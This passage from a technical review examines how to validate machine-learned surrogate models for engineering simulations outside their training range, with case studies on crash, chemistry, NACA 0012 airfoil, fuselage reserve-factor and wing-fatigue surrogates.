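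Networks in an ensemble can share an error inside the training range too. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained ten networks on 85 simulations of a car's bumper beam hitting a barrier, then tested them on five more. Only two sheet thicknesses varied between simulations. Nine of the networks had nearly identical average errors of about 2.5%. An interval of two standard deviations either side of the networks' average prediction should contain about 95% of the simulated displacements, but it contained only 42%.

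In two of the test runs, the intervals were 2 to 4 mm wide and contained only 5 or 6% of the simulated values. Both runs were within the stated range of thicknesses, so extrapolation does not explain the failure. Coverage in the other three runs was about 66%, largely because the tenth network had trained badly and disagreed with the rest. Five runs are too few to estimate how often the networks agree on a wrong value, but even one such case shows that their agreement is not evidence of accuracy.

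In *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry*, Janssen, Branca and Buck (2026) trained ensembles of five networks to predict how the composition of interstellar gas changes over 10,000 years. Their testing framework includes an extrapolation test, which cuts each training history short and scores the surrogate on the part it has not seen, but they concentrated on estimating uncertainty and report no results from that test. Their test cases came from the same distribution as the training cases, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

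The quality of the uncertainty estimates depended heavily on the networks' design. The correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error ranged from 0.51 to 0.82 for two fairly plain designs, but never exceeded 0.43 for two designs that first compress the chemistry into a few variables. In an ensemble of networks with one of these compressing designs, the members' predictions for one set of gas clouds typically differed by about 2% but were wrong by a factor of about 80.

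Janssen and colleagues ran one test that may have involved extrapolation. A simulation of a gas cloud has to update the chemistry repeatedly, so they used each surrogate's output as its next starting point. In one case, the typical error grew from a factor of 1.3 to nearly 9. They suspect that repeated use moved the surrogate into states outside its training data. If so, a surrogate can extrapolate without anyone intending it to.

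### Does stated uncertainty rise with the true error?

The most direct evidence comes from Lawal and colleagues, who compared 12 methods of estimating uncertainty on seven engineering datasets. For five datasets, they withheld all data beyond a limit from training, such as concrete older than 28 days, a power plant's hottest hours, or a yacht hull's highest speeds. For the other two, they tested the methods under changed conditions, one with an engine fault absent from the training data and the other with an air-quality sensor's first winter. The target coverage was 95% for every method.

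| Method | Coverage inside | Coverage outside | Width of intervals outside, as a share of the output's full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 70% | 56% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 65% | 31% |
| Quantile random forest | 93% | 55% | 26% |

Monte Carlo dropout makes repeated predictions with one network while switching off random units. In Chavare's study, its intervals contained every simulated value in the five test runs, but their coverage here was only 65%. A quantile random forest is one of the surrogates made of decision trees. These averages combine two kinds of test. Across the 11 methods that always gave an interval, coverage averaged 46% on the five datasets with true extrapolation and 81% on the two with changed conditions.

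Stated uncertainty tended to rise with the true error. For the deep ensemble, interval width and error outside the training range had a median rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean that the widest intervals always went with the largest errors. However, the intervals did not widen enough. An ensemble like this can help engineers decide which predictions to check first, but its standard deviation is too small to set a margin.

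The Gaussian process achieved higher coverage by giving wider intervals, which were sometimes too wide to be useful. On a dataset of ship engines, one version covered every withheld value with intervals twice as wide as the full range of the output.

*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) ranks the two methods differently. In its tests outside the training region, the Gaussian process predicted more accurately, but the deep ensemble scored better on a measure that also penalises poor uncertainty estimates. The paper concludes that deep ensembles are the best method overall. Lawal and colleagues found no consistent ranking across their datasets, so that conclusion may not hold for other problems.

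Of the 12 methods, only a form of conformal prediction, which calibrates intervals on held-out data, mostly kept its coverage. However, it gave no usable interval for 98% of the points in the five extrapolation datasets.

### A protocol for withholding a regime

A useful test has to resemble how engineers will use the surrogate, and they have to decide what counts as a pass before seeing the results.

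1. Choose the input that is most likely to leave the training range in service, such as load, speed or thickness. Remove a whole region at that end before anyone fits or tunes a model. Keep all the data from one specimen or machine on the same side of the split.
2. Write down the acceptance limit. It should state the largest unsafe error the margin can absorb, the lowest acceptable coverage, the widest useful interval and the number of test cases.
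3. Fit and tune the surrogate on the remaining data only.
4. Measure how far each withheld case is from the nearest training case. A simple method is to divide every input by its standard deviation in the training data and take the straight-line distance.
5. Plot the signed error and the coverage against that distance. An overall average can hide a steady decline towards the far end.
6. Compare the results with the limit once. If the surrogate fails and engineers improve it using the withheld data, they need a new withheld region for the next test.

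Engineers should set the acceptance limit from the safety margin, before they see the test errors. In the fuselage example, underestimating the stress by 18% used up the whole factor of two on the inspection interval, so a limit for that use would have to be well below 18%. If engineers choose the limit after seeing a worst error of 15%, they will be tempted to justify 15%.

The number of test cases matters because a poor surrogate can pass a small test by luck. If its intervals cover only 85% of true values, there is still about an 18% chance that they will contain at least 19 of 20 independent test values and so appear to reach 95% coverage.

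The distance in step 4 is only a rough guide because it weights all inputs equally. In the reactor study, the error grew by a factor of 27.7 for overpotential and 1.16 for temperature at the same relative distance. Engineers should also plot each important input separately.

Distance also can't reveal a change in something that the surrogate doesn't take as an input. When Lawal and colleagues tested the air-quality sensor in winter, at most 1.6% of the readings were outside the training range on any one input. But cold weather and ageing had changed how the sensor responded to carbon monoxide. The Gaussian process's monthly coverage was at least 93% on held-out data from the earlier months, but only 69 to 74% from December to March.

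### Why one success need not carry over

Passing a test in one withheld regime shows that a surrogate's form suits the physics there, but the physics in another regime may be different or more nonlinear. In Lawal and colleagues' tests, the typical prediction error grew by a factor of 1.4 for the power plant in hot weather and by a factor of 70 for the yacht at high speed. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar contrast within a single wind-turbine simulator, where extending the wind range reduced accuracy far more than extending the wave range.

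Performance inside the training range is also an unreliable guide to which model will work best outside it. Lawal and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process's standard kernel with others that performed better on data from inside the range. This raised coverage outside the range from 8% to 48% for the buildings but lowered it from 100% to 80% for the ship engines. Across all the models they tuned, improvement inside the range was almost uncorrelated with performance under the most severe changes (rank correlation 0.04).

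Engineers can reduce this problem by withholding several regimes in turn and reporting the worst result, not the average. They can also withhold regions at increasing distances from the training data to see whether the error grows steadily or suddenly. Neither test covers the region beyond the last data point. To rely on the surrogate there, engineers need either new data or a physical reason to expect the same behaviour, such as a known formula or a conservation law.

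### Running the simulator at the doubtful point

An engineer who doubts a surrogate's prediction can run the simulator at that point and add the result to the training data. Adaptive sampling does this systematically. Engineers fit a surrogate to a modest number of simulations, run a new simulation where the surrogate is most uncertain or where it predicts the failure boundary, and fit the surrogate again. They repeat this until new results no longer change the decision.

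Checking the chosen designs with the simulator is often the best option. Verrinder and Markham's simulator takes about 20 seconds per design, so checking their 37 chosen designs probably took about 12 minutes. That check exposed the 26.5% error, which the average score on 750 held-out designs had not indicated.

New data extend the training range, but the surrogate can still fail beyond it. Suppose the engineer with the column adds an exact result at r = 0.8 and fits a cubic through all four points. The prediction at r = 0.9 improves from 62% too low to 31% too low, which is still far from safe.

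Adaptive sampling also needs a good way to find the points where the surrogate's predictions are doubtful. If it relies on disagreement within an ensemble, it will miss points where all the networks make the same error. Some checks at randomly chosen points are therefore worth running, even where the estimated uncertainty is low.

Sending doubtful cases back to the original solver reduces the surrogate's speed advantage. In the chemistry study, the simpler ensembles caught more than 80% of the worst 1% of errors while flagging fewer than 20% of predictions. If a simulation sent 20% of its cases back to the solver and each took the usual time, the calculation could run at most five times as fast as with the solver alone, however fast the surrogate was.

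Some controllers must act before a simulator could finish running. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (Kumar, Clauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a surrogate for tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that confine hot plasma for nuclear fusion. The surrogate predicts how fast the plasma will move up or down if it becomes unstable. The original solver takes about three minutes per case, but a control system has tens of milliseconds or less to act. Engineers can add simulations to the training data beforehand, but if the plasma enters a state the training data doesn't cover, the controller has to use the surrogate's prediction or switch to a cautious response.

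In other cases there is no simulator to run, because engineers fitted the surrogate to physical tests, and another test would take months or destroy expensive hardware. Or the simulator may be unreliable at the doubtful point, so running it again would not help. Kumar and colleagues trained partly on synthetic data for SPARC, a tokamak that has not yet produced experimental data to check their solver against.

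## An airfoil surrogate checked against experiment

The laser, reactor and chemistry studies compared each surrogate only with its simulator. Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions on NACA 0012 Airfoil*, also compared their surrogate with wind-tunnel measurements, so they could see how much of its error came from the simulator. The surrogate predicts lift and drag on the NACA 0012 airfoil, a symmetric wing cross-section that NASA uses as a standard case for checking turbulence models.

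### The simulations and the held-out points

The surrogate has two inputs. One is the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the airfoil. The other is the Reynolds number, which compares the air's momentum with its viscosity:

Re = ρVc/μ

Here ρ is the air's density, V its speed, c the airfoil's length from front to back, and μ the air's viscosity. Kirsch and colleagues kept the speed at 52 m/s and the length at 1 m, and varied the viscosity to get Reynolds numbers of 2, 6 and 8.95 million. The angles ran from −10° to 10°. The outputs are the lift and drag coefficients, which are the lift and drag forces scaled by the airfoil's size and the air's density and speed.

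They ran the simulations in Ansys Fluent, a commercial flow solver. It solved the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the average flow and rely on an approximate model, here k-ω SST, for the effect of turbulent fluctuations. That approximation keeps the amount of computation manageable, but it's also an obvious source of error.

The surrogate is a small neural network that took about 17 seconds to train, according to the slides for the talk *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction on NACA 0012 Airfoil* (2024). Kirsch and colleagues held out a random tenth of the simulations for each training run. Because this left only five points to predict, which suggests a dataset of about 50, they trained the network 100 times with different random splits and averaged the predictions at each angle.

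A separate test held out each tenth of the data in turn. The root-mean-square error was 0.00057 for the lift coefficient and 0.00022 for the drag coefficient. At a 6° angle of attack, this airfoil has a lift coefficient of about 0.65 and a drag coefficient of about 0.01, so the errors are roughly 0.1% and 2% of those values.

### Matching the simulator and matching reality

Such small errors don't show how accurate the simulator itself is. Suppose the true lift on a wing is 100 kN and the simulation gives 90 kN. A surrogate within 1% of the simulation predicts between 89.1 and 90.9 kN, which is 9.1 to 10.9% too low. A surrogate within 0.1% of the simulation would still be 9.9 to 10.1% too low. An engineer who set a margin from the held-out error of 1% would allow for about a tenth of the real error.

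The airfoil surrogate has the same problem. Its error relative to experiment was below 20% over most of the range, a much weaker result than on the held-out test. The percentage error in lift was higher near 0°, where lift is close to zero. The surrogate's error closely followed the simulation's across angles, and Kirsch and colleagues concluded that most of it came from the simulation. At some angles the surrogate was closer to experiment than the simulation was, but only because its small deviations from the simulation happened to be in the right direction.

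### The comparison error and its uncertainty

The study follows V&V 20, a 2009 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) for validating simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer. The standard starts with the comparison error, E = S − D, where S is the simulation result and D is the measured value. Kirsch and colleagues calculate the same difference for the surrogate, using its prediction in place of S.

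E is not exactly the model's error, because the measurement is imperfect and so is the numerical solution. V&V 20 combines these uncertainties into a validation uncertainty. Kirsch and colleagues added a fourth term for the surrogate:

U_val = √(U_num² + U_input² + U_D² + U_surr²)

They intend each term to be a 95% limit. The model's error should then lie between E − U_val and E + U_val.

| Term | What it covers | How they estimated it | Size |
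|---|---|---|---|
| U_num | Finite mesh in the simulation | Grid convergence index | Generally below 0.01 for lift, 0.001 for drag |
| U_input | Uncertain inputs to the simulation | Not estimated | Unknown |
| U_D | Wind-tunnel measurement | Repeated measurements near 0° | 0.004 for lift, 0.0002 for drag |
| U_surr | Differences between training runs | Largest prediction minus the average | Nearly always below 10% |

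The 2009 standard does not include the surrogate term. An ASME subcommittee has been working on a separate framework for machine-learned models, according to *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*.

Suppose the surrogate predicts a drag coefficient of 0.0110 and the measured value is 0.0100, so E is 0.0010. If U_num is 0.0003, U_D is 0.0002 and U_surr is 0.0004, the validation uncertainty is about 0.0005. The surrogate's prediction is then too high by 0.0005 to 0.0015, or 5 to 15% of the measured drag. With a coarser mesh and a U_num of 0.0010, the validation uncertainty would be 0.0011, and the interval would include zero. The prediction would be no better, but the engineers could no longer tell whether the model was wrong, a weakness that NASA's overlap test shares.

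In the airfoil study, most of the intervals excluded zero, so the surrogate's error was real. Kirsch and colleagues drew uncertainty bands around its predictions, but the bands were too narrow to contain most of the measurements. This is expected because U_val describes how accurately they had measured the error, not how large it was. A designer who used U_val alone as a margin would leave out the error itself, E, which here was often larger than U_val.

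V&V 20 also does not set a pass mark. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022) explain in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* that validation under the standard assesses the model's error, whether or not that error meets a requirement.

### A factor of safety that adds no strength

A flow solver divides the space around the airfoil into cells, and its answer depends on their size. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* explains that this error should approach zero as the cells shrink. Kirsch and colleagues used meshes of 240,000, 960,000 and 3.84 million cells, halving the cell width each time, and estimated the remaining error with the grid convergence index:

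GCI = F × |f₂ − f₁| / (rᵖ − 1)

where f₁ is the result on the finest mesh, f₂ the result on the next, and r the ratio of cell widths, which is 2. The order of accuracy, p, describes how quickly the error shrinks. They calculated it from all three results, with f₃ for the coarsest mesh:

p = ln[(f₃ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₁)] / ln r

They then limited p to between 0.5 and 2. The "factor of safety" F is 1.25 if the calculated order is within 10% of the theoretical one, and 3 otherwise.

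The table shows three invented sets of drag coefficients with the same results on the two finer meshes.

| Coarse | Medium | Fine | Calculated p | F | GCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0120 | 0.0104 | 0.0100 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.00017 |
| 0.0112 | 0.0104 | 0.0100 | 1 | 3 | 0.0012 |
| 0.0108 | 0.0104 | 0.0100 | 0, raised to 0.5 | 3 | 0.0029 |

In the first row, each refinement changes the answer by a quarter as much as the one before, so the remaining error is probably small. In the last row, the changes are not shrinking, and the index is 17 times as large as in the first.

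The factor in this formula multiplies an estimate of numerical error and is not a structural safety factor. The index can't detect a poor turbulence model, because refining the mesh only brings the answer closer to the exact solution of the same approximate equations.

Kirsch and colleagues report an average difference of under 5% between the coarse and medium meshes, and a similar difference between the medium and fine ones. They considered this good enough for a study about method, but for a safety decision it would be a reason to refine the mesh further. On one test case, though, their index gave a larger uncertainty than a newer Sandia tool that uses four meshes.

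### How much the other terms leave out

The missing input term could be large. Eça, Kerkvliet and Toxopeus (2025) assumed an angle of attack accurate to ±0.2° in a similar exercise on another airfoil (*Validation Tools for the Assessment of Modelling Errors*). The NACA 0012's lift coefficient rises by about 0.11 per degree, so the same assumption here would make the coefficient uncertain by 0.022. That is more than twice the usual upper value of the numerical term and over five times the experimental one. Including it would raise the validation uncertainty for lift from about 0.011 to 0.024, leaving the surrogate term aside. Kirsch and colleagues acknowledge that input uncertainty could be significant and suggest examining the turbulence level in the incoming air and the constants in the turbulence model.

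Their experimental term comes from two measurements near 0°, which they applied at every angle. It also doesn't account for the choice of experiment. The simulation assumes that the air next to the airfoil is turbulent everywhere, so wind-tunnel engineers glue grit near the front edge to make it turbulent. The original NASA report, as quoted in the slides, found that grit wrapped around the front edge reduced the maximum lift-to-drag ratio by 20 to 30% compared with a strip further back. An engineer who compared the simulation with the wrong set of measurements could mistake the effect of the grit for an error in the model.

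The surrogate term is a simple measure of ensemble disagreement, so it misses any error that all the training runs share. It is also small for a 95% limit, because each angle had only three to seven predictions. The largest of five predictions from a normal distribution exceeds their average by about 1.2 standard deviations, whereas a 95% interval needs 1.96.

### Where they tested the surrogate

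The comparison with experiment covered angles of attack from about −4° to 10°, while the surrogate's training data went down to −10°. The lack of measurements below −4° is less serious because the airfoil is symmetric, so it should produce the same drag at −8° as at 8°, with the lift reversed. This symmetry, which most shapes lack, is a physical reason to trust predictions outside the tested conditions.

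Kirsch and colleagues also compared the surrogate with measurements at a Reynolds number of 4 million, where they had run no simulations. It was about as accurate there as at the other three Reynolds numbers. They infer that this should hold for any prediction between training points, but one intermediate value is too little evidence for such a general conclusion. Lift and drag change smoothly between 2 and 6 million, and a surrogate with more inputs could have much larger gaps in its data. They also had to interpolate the numerical uncertainty at 4 million from the values on either side.

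The surrogate was not tested outside its training range. That range stops at an angle of attack of 10° because the flow soon starts to separate from the airfoil and the lift stops rising in proportion to the angle. Some simulations near 15° failed to converge. However, the wind-tunnel measurements continue to around 20°, so engineers could already compare the surrogate with experiment at angles beyond its training range.

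### Estimating the error where nobody has measured it

Engineers often need a prediction at a condition where they have no measurement, so they can't calculate a comparison error there. Peltier, Ghia and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Modeling Errors at an Application Point Using Regression*, describe a method under development as a supplement to V&V 20. The method fits a trend to the errors at tested conditions and uses it to estimate the error elsewhere.

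1. Calculate the upper and lower limits on the model's error, E plus or minus the validation uncertainty, at each tested condition.
2. Fit one trend to the upper limits and another to the lower limits, giving more weight to conditions with less uncertainty.
3. Evaluate both trends at the new condition.
4. Estimate how uncertain each trend is there, from how far the points lie from it and how well they determine its coefficients. Combine this with the numerical uncertainty of the new simulation by taking the square root of the sum of squares.
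5. Raise the upper limit and lower the lower limit by the result.

They assume the inputs at the new condition are known exactly. The same steps work for a surrogate if E is its prediction minus the measurement.

The fitted trend is also a surrogate, but for the error instead of the lift, and it extrapolates whenever the new condition lies outside the range of the experiments. Suppose a model understates drag by 2 + 0.05α² per cent at an angle of attack of α degrees. Engineers don't know this formula, but they measure the error every 2° from 0° to 10°, with an uncertainty of one percentage point in each measurement. They fit straight lines and ignore the numerical uncertainty at the new angle.

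| Angle | Estimated range of the error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 2.2 to 5.5% | 3.3% |
| 14° | 6.4 to 10.3% | 11.8% |
| 18° | 8.2 to 12.5% | 18.2% |

The method works at 5°, between the experiments, but fails at 14° and 18°. The range widens only from 3.3 to 4.3 percentage points because the calculation assumes that the errors follow a straight line. The engineers would have little reason to doubt this assumption, since the line passes within 0.7 points of every measured error, which is less than the uncertainty of each measurement.

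*Predictions Outside the Validation Domain*, from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, explains that this is particularly dangerous because the main unknown outside the tested region quickly becomes whether the model's simplifications still hold. A turbulence model that works for smooth flow over an airfoil may fail once the flow separates, and this failure may not be detectable from errors measured before separation.

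Eça and colleagues tried the regression on the Eppler 387 airfoil. They fitted it to errors at six angles from −1° to 9°, then estimated the errors at 0°, 4° and 8° and compared these estimates with errors measured directly. All three angles were between tested ones, so the comparison checked interpolation.

### A second study of the same airfoil

*Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application* (Kirsch, Rider and Fathi, 2025) describes a new study, separate from the 2024 one. It uses the same airfoil and flow solver, but the surrogate has a third input, the Mach number (the air's speed divided by the speed of sound), and the simulations cover a much larger range of conditions. *Robust Assessment of Surrogate Model Credibility*, listed by the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, is the 2024 paper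 under another title, with the same report number.

The newer study compares how the surrogate performs near the edges of its training range and further inside. It also fits a regression to the validation error, which the 2024 study did not do, and checks the estimates at several points held out of the training data. Those points can test extrapolation of the error only if they lie beyond the experiments used to fit the regression.

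## A neural network that predicts fuselage reserve factors

The airfoil surrogate had only two inputs, so engineers could see on a graph where its training data ended. A surrogate for the strength of a fuselage needs many more inputs, which makes the edge of the training range much harder to find. *Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a ten-step procedure for validating a surrogate. Airbus and the Technical University of Madrid collaborated on the work, which was first released as a preprint in 2024.

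### What the network predicts

Lengthwise stiffeners called stringers support the skin of a fuselage. A stiffened panel can fail in several ways, such as buckling under compression or tearing under tension, and engineers calculate a reserve factor for each. The lowest one determines whether the panel passes. The required load already includes the safety factor of 1.5, so a panel with a true reserve factor of 0.95 would fail at about 1.43 times limit load, but it would wrongly pass if a surrogate predicted 1.05.

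Engineers repeat these calculations for many panels and flight manoeuvres, so surrogates are attractive. In *Surrogate Modeling for Composite Aircraft Structure Optimization*, Grihon, Alestra and colleagues (2014) fitted surrogates to databases of reserve factors for carbon-fibre fuselage panels. They reported good accuracy and a tenfold reduction in stored data.

The network in *Towards certification* takes 26 features describing the structure's internal loads and geometry, and predicts one value for each of six failure modes. These values are on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 5, where higher is safer. They are not ordinary reserve factors, so 1 is not the pass mark, and an error of 0.1 is not an error of 0.1 in the reserve factor.

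On a logarithmic scale, a fixed error corresponds to a fixed ratio. A prediction that was 0.1 too high would overstate the reserve factor by 7% if the logarithm were base 2, and by 26% if it were base 10. Engineers would therefore have to convert the errors back to ordinary reserve factors before comparing them with a margin.

### Why an R² of 0.999 can hide dangerous errors

Lacasa and colleagues tested the network on about a million points. For one failure mode, R² was 0.999. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true values, so the root-mean-square error was √0.001, or about 3%, of the true values' standard deviation. R² does not measure how the errors are distributed.

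Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1 on the 0-to-5 scale. On 999,900 of a million test points, the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03. On the other 100, the network overstates the value by 1. The average squared error is then 0.001, and R² is still 0.999. An engineer who looked only at R² would not know about the 100 bad predictions.

One way to estimate how often large errors occur is to fit a standard curve to all the errors and use its tails. Lacasa and colleagues tried a normal (Gaussian) curve and a Laplace curve, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Both underestimated the largest errors. The table uses the invented example above to show how inaccurate this method can be. It gives the number of errors per million larger than a given size, in either direction, when all three distributions have the same standard deviation.

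| Size of error | Normal curve | Laplace curve | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 3 standard deviations | 2,700 | 14,400 | 1,700 |
| Over 5 standard deviations | 0.6 | 850 | 100 |
| Over 10 standard deviations | Effectively 0 | 0.7 | 100 |

The Laplace curve looks conservative at 3 and 5 standard deviations, where it predicts far more errors than actually occur. Beyond 10 standard deviations, it predicts fewer than one error, but 100 occur. A margin based on either curve could be much too small for the errors that matter most.

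Lacasa and colleagues define error as the true value minus the predicted one, so a negative error means the network overstated the reserve factor, which is the dangerous direction. Some of the largest errors were negative.

### Percentiles and the bootstrap

The alternative to fitting a curve is to take percentiles directly from the errors. If the 2.5th percentile is −0.08, then 2.5% of the test points have errors below −0.08. This requires no assumption about the shape of the tails.

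A percentile calculated from a finite test set is an estimate, so Lacasa and colleagues use the bootstrap to measure its uncertainty. They draw a new sample of the same size from the test errors, allowing repeats, and recalculate the percentile. They repeat this many times and take the range of the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval for the percentile.

With a million test points this interval can be very narrow, but it doesn't limit how large the errors can be. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile leaves out 25,000 errors on the dangerous side, and the interval around the percentile doesn't show how large they are. Redrawing the same errors also can't produce one larger than the largest in the test.

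This simple bootstrap treats the test points as independent. If many of them come from the same manoeuvre or from neighbouring parts of one panel, their errors are likely to be similar, and a million points may contain much less information than a million independent points would.

### Errors that depend on where the panel is

The network's errors also varied with the stringer and with the predicted value, so a single interval for the whole fuselage can have the right coverage on average but not at particular stringers. Suppose an interval covers 98% of the true values at 45 stringers but only 68% at the other five. Its overall coverage is still 95%.

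Every aircraft of the type would share those errors, so engineers need percentiles for each location, although each percentile is then calculated from fewer test points.

Grouping by predicted value is also useful because engineers using the network always know the prediction but not the true reserve factor. They can look up how accurate similar predictions were. The predictions closest to the pass mark need the most attention, since a small overestimate there can turn a fail into a pass.

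### Convex hulls

Engineers also need a way to decide whether a new set of 26 inputs is inside the training range.

A common definition uses the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training points. With two inputs, it is the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points on a graph. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the standard definition, in which a prediction is interpolation if the new point is in the hull or on its boundary and extrapolation otherwise. In algebra, a point x is in the hull of the training points x₁ to x_N if

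x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

for some weights w that are all at least zero and add up to 1.

Suppose the training data contain three panels: one with a 100 kN load and 1 mm skin, one with 100 kN and 3 mm, and one with 300 kN and 3 mm. A panel with 200 kN and 2.5 mm is in the hull, with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A panel with 250 kN and 1.5 mm is outside it, even though each input is within its own range, so the hull test correctly flags this heavy load on a thin skin as a new combination.

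With many inputs, constructing the hull takes an enormous amount of computation. In the worst case, the hull of 1,000 points in 26 dimensions has about 10²⁹ flat faces. Engineers can instead use linear programming to search for suitable weights, but they have to repeat the search for every new point, with one unknown weight per training point.

A more basic problem is that most new points may be outside the hull even when they come from the same source as the training data. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with a million training photographs and 100,000 test photographs, using random projection to reduce each one to a short list of numbers. With 10 numbers per image, 81% of the test images were in the hull of the training images. This fell to 48% with 20 numbers and 22% with 30. In their experiments on artificial data, the training set had to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions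 to keep the same share of new points in the hull.

Judging by the figures for 20 and 30 dimensions, a hull test on this network would probably reject many ordinary cases. However, aircraft loads differ from photographs, and the 26 features may behave like fewer if some are fixed combinations of others. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being in the hull is a poor indicator of accuracy, since networks often predict accurately outside it.

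Bonnasse-Gahot disputes part of this, though he also considers the hull the wrong criterion. He examined the values inside trained networks, just before the output, and found that a few dimensions could describe them. In that smaller space, most test points were in the hull.

The hull can also cover too much. If the training data form two clusters, one at low loads and one at high loads, the hull includes the empty space between them. A panel that starts to buckle at an intermediate load could behave in a way that isn't represented in either cluster.

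### The proximity method

Lacasa and colleagues instead check how far each test point is from the training data. They judge whether it is near or far by comparing that distance with the distances between training points.

1. For each training point, find the distance to the nearest other training point.
2. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these distances as the lower and upper limits.
3. For each test point, find the distance to the nearest training point.
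4. Flag the test point as too close if this distance is below the lower limit, or as isolated if it is above the upper one.
5. Accept the split between training and test data if at least 95% of the test points are within the limits.

Suppose the distance limits are 0.02 and 0.30. A test point 0.01 from a training point is nearly a copy of it, so predicting it correctly proves little. A point 0.45 away is isolated, and its error may be unusually large. Checking for points that are too close is a strength of the method because it can catch the near-duplicates that Roohi warned about in random splits.

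There are three checks on the split, and the first covers the method used to make it. The same case should also have almost no chance of appearing in both sets, and each input should have a similar distribution in both. The distribution check uses standard statistical tests on one input at a time, so it can't detect a new combination of familiar values.

With 26 inputs, distance can also fail to flag a point where one input is outside its training range. Suppose a test point is 1.0 from its nearest training point, with the difference spread over 25 inputs. If the remaining input then moves 0.5 beyond its training range, the distance rises only to √(1.0² + 0.5²) = 1.12. After this 12% increase, the distance may well still be below the upper limit, even if that input is the load that causes buckling.

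### Why passing the checks does not test extrapolation

The acceptance rule requires the test data to resemble the training data. This is sensible for estimating accuracy inside the training range, but it rules out testing the network on a regime withheld from training.

Suppose Airbus left the most heavily loaded 10% of cases out of the training data and used them as the test set. If those loads were far enough from the rest, most test points would be isolated, and the split would fail the 95% rule. The pipeline would then require a different split, even though the test was meant to show how the network performs at higher loads. An engineer who wanted to use the network for a heavier version of the aircraft would therefore learn nothing about its accuracy there from a successful validation.

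In service, engineers could still use the distances to decide which cases to send back to the original stress analysis. This would also flag about 2.5% of ordinary cases, because the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile.

### Adding data and estimating uncertainty

The ten steps include loops, so engineers can return to an earlier step and improve the network before accepting it. A late step, data augmentation, adds cases to the training set. Engineers can extend the training range by running the original stress analysis on new combinations of load and geometry. Blending existing cases may make the network's output smoother, but it adds no information about how a panel behaves at higher loads.

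The last part of the pipeline is an uncertainty model, which attaches an interval to each prediction. It accounts for how errors vary with the stringer and the predicted value, so it can give a wider interval where the network has been less accurate. This is much more useful for setting a margin than a single average error.

However, Lacasa and colleagues combine intervals from different groupings by taking their intersection, the range they all share. This is the narrowest choice, although they call it the most conservative. Suppose errors at one stringer usually lie between −0.10 and 0.06, while errors for similar predicted values lie between −0.04 and 0.12. The intersection runs from −0.04 to 0.06. For a prediction of 1.50, the lowest plausible true value would be 1.46, although the errors at that stringer suggest it could be 1.40.

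If each interval covers 95% of cases, their intersection might cover only 90%, because a case has to be inside both. A range that includes both intervals, here −0.10 to 0.12, would cover at least 95%. For a safety decision, engineers should use the lower of the two lower limits.

The uncertainty model also has no errors from which to set intervals for loads the test did not include.

### The same checks on wing fatigue

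Several of the same researchers later worked with Airbus Defence & Space on a surrogate for fatigue life, described in *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues, 2025). It covers 38 places on the wing of a military aircraft and seven types of mission. Its neural networks first predict stresses from flight conditions such as speed, altitude and weight, then predict the fatigue damage those stresses cause. The result is the number of flights before a detectable crack starts.

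The average error in fatigue life was 11.4%, but the median was only 3.6%, because a few errors were very large, up to 425%. Those errors were for parts that should last more than a million flights, where a wrong answer hardly matters. For lives between 1,000 and a million flights, the average error was 4.0% and the largest was 17.7%, so the overall average makes the surrogate look worse than it is for the cases that matter.

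They then used a separate set of cases to estimate that 95% of the errors should not exceed 13.5%. In the test set, 95.2% of the errors were within this limit, with a 95% confidence interval of 88.3 to 98.7%. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't meet the standard of a 95/95 limit, because the true coverage could plausibly be as low as 88%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of having so few cases. The 13.5% limit also applies equally to overestimates and underestimates of life, although only overestimates are dangerous. Ladrón and colleagues suggest penalising overestimates more heavily in future training.

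Of 121 test points, the proximity method flagged three as too close to the training data and eight as isolated. The average error was 0.76% for the close points and 10.21% for the isolated ones. This difference supports using distance from the training data as a warning, although it is based on only 11 points.

It also means that only 110 of the 121 points, or 91%, were within the limits, while the original acceptance rule required 95%. Two inputs, the number of flights and the flight time, also had significantly different distributions in the two sets. Ladrón and colleagues still judged the split adequate. That may be reasonable, since a test set drawn from the same distribution as the training data would have 11 or more points outside the limits about 4% of the time. But a rule that engineers can set aside after seeing the result gives much weaker assurance than one they have to follow.

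For each place on the wing, the networks were trained on five missions and tested on a sixth. This is stricter than a random split, but it isn't a withheld-regime test, because the mission left out at one place could be in the training data for another. Some of mission A's altitudes and weights were unusual, and its average error in steady flight stress was 1.12%, compared with 0.60 to 0.79% for the other missions. Leaving mission A out of training everywhere would have better tested how the networks handle a new kind of flying.

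### Small changes in the loads

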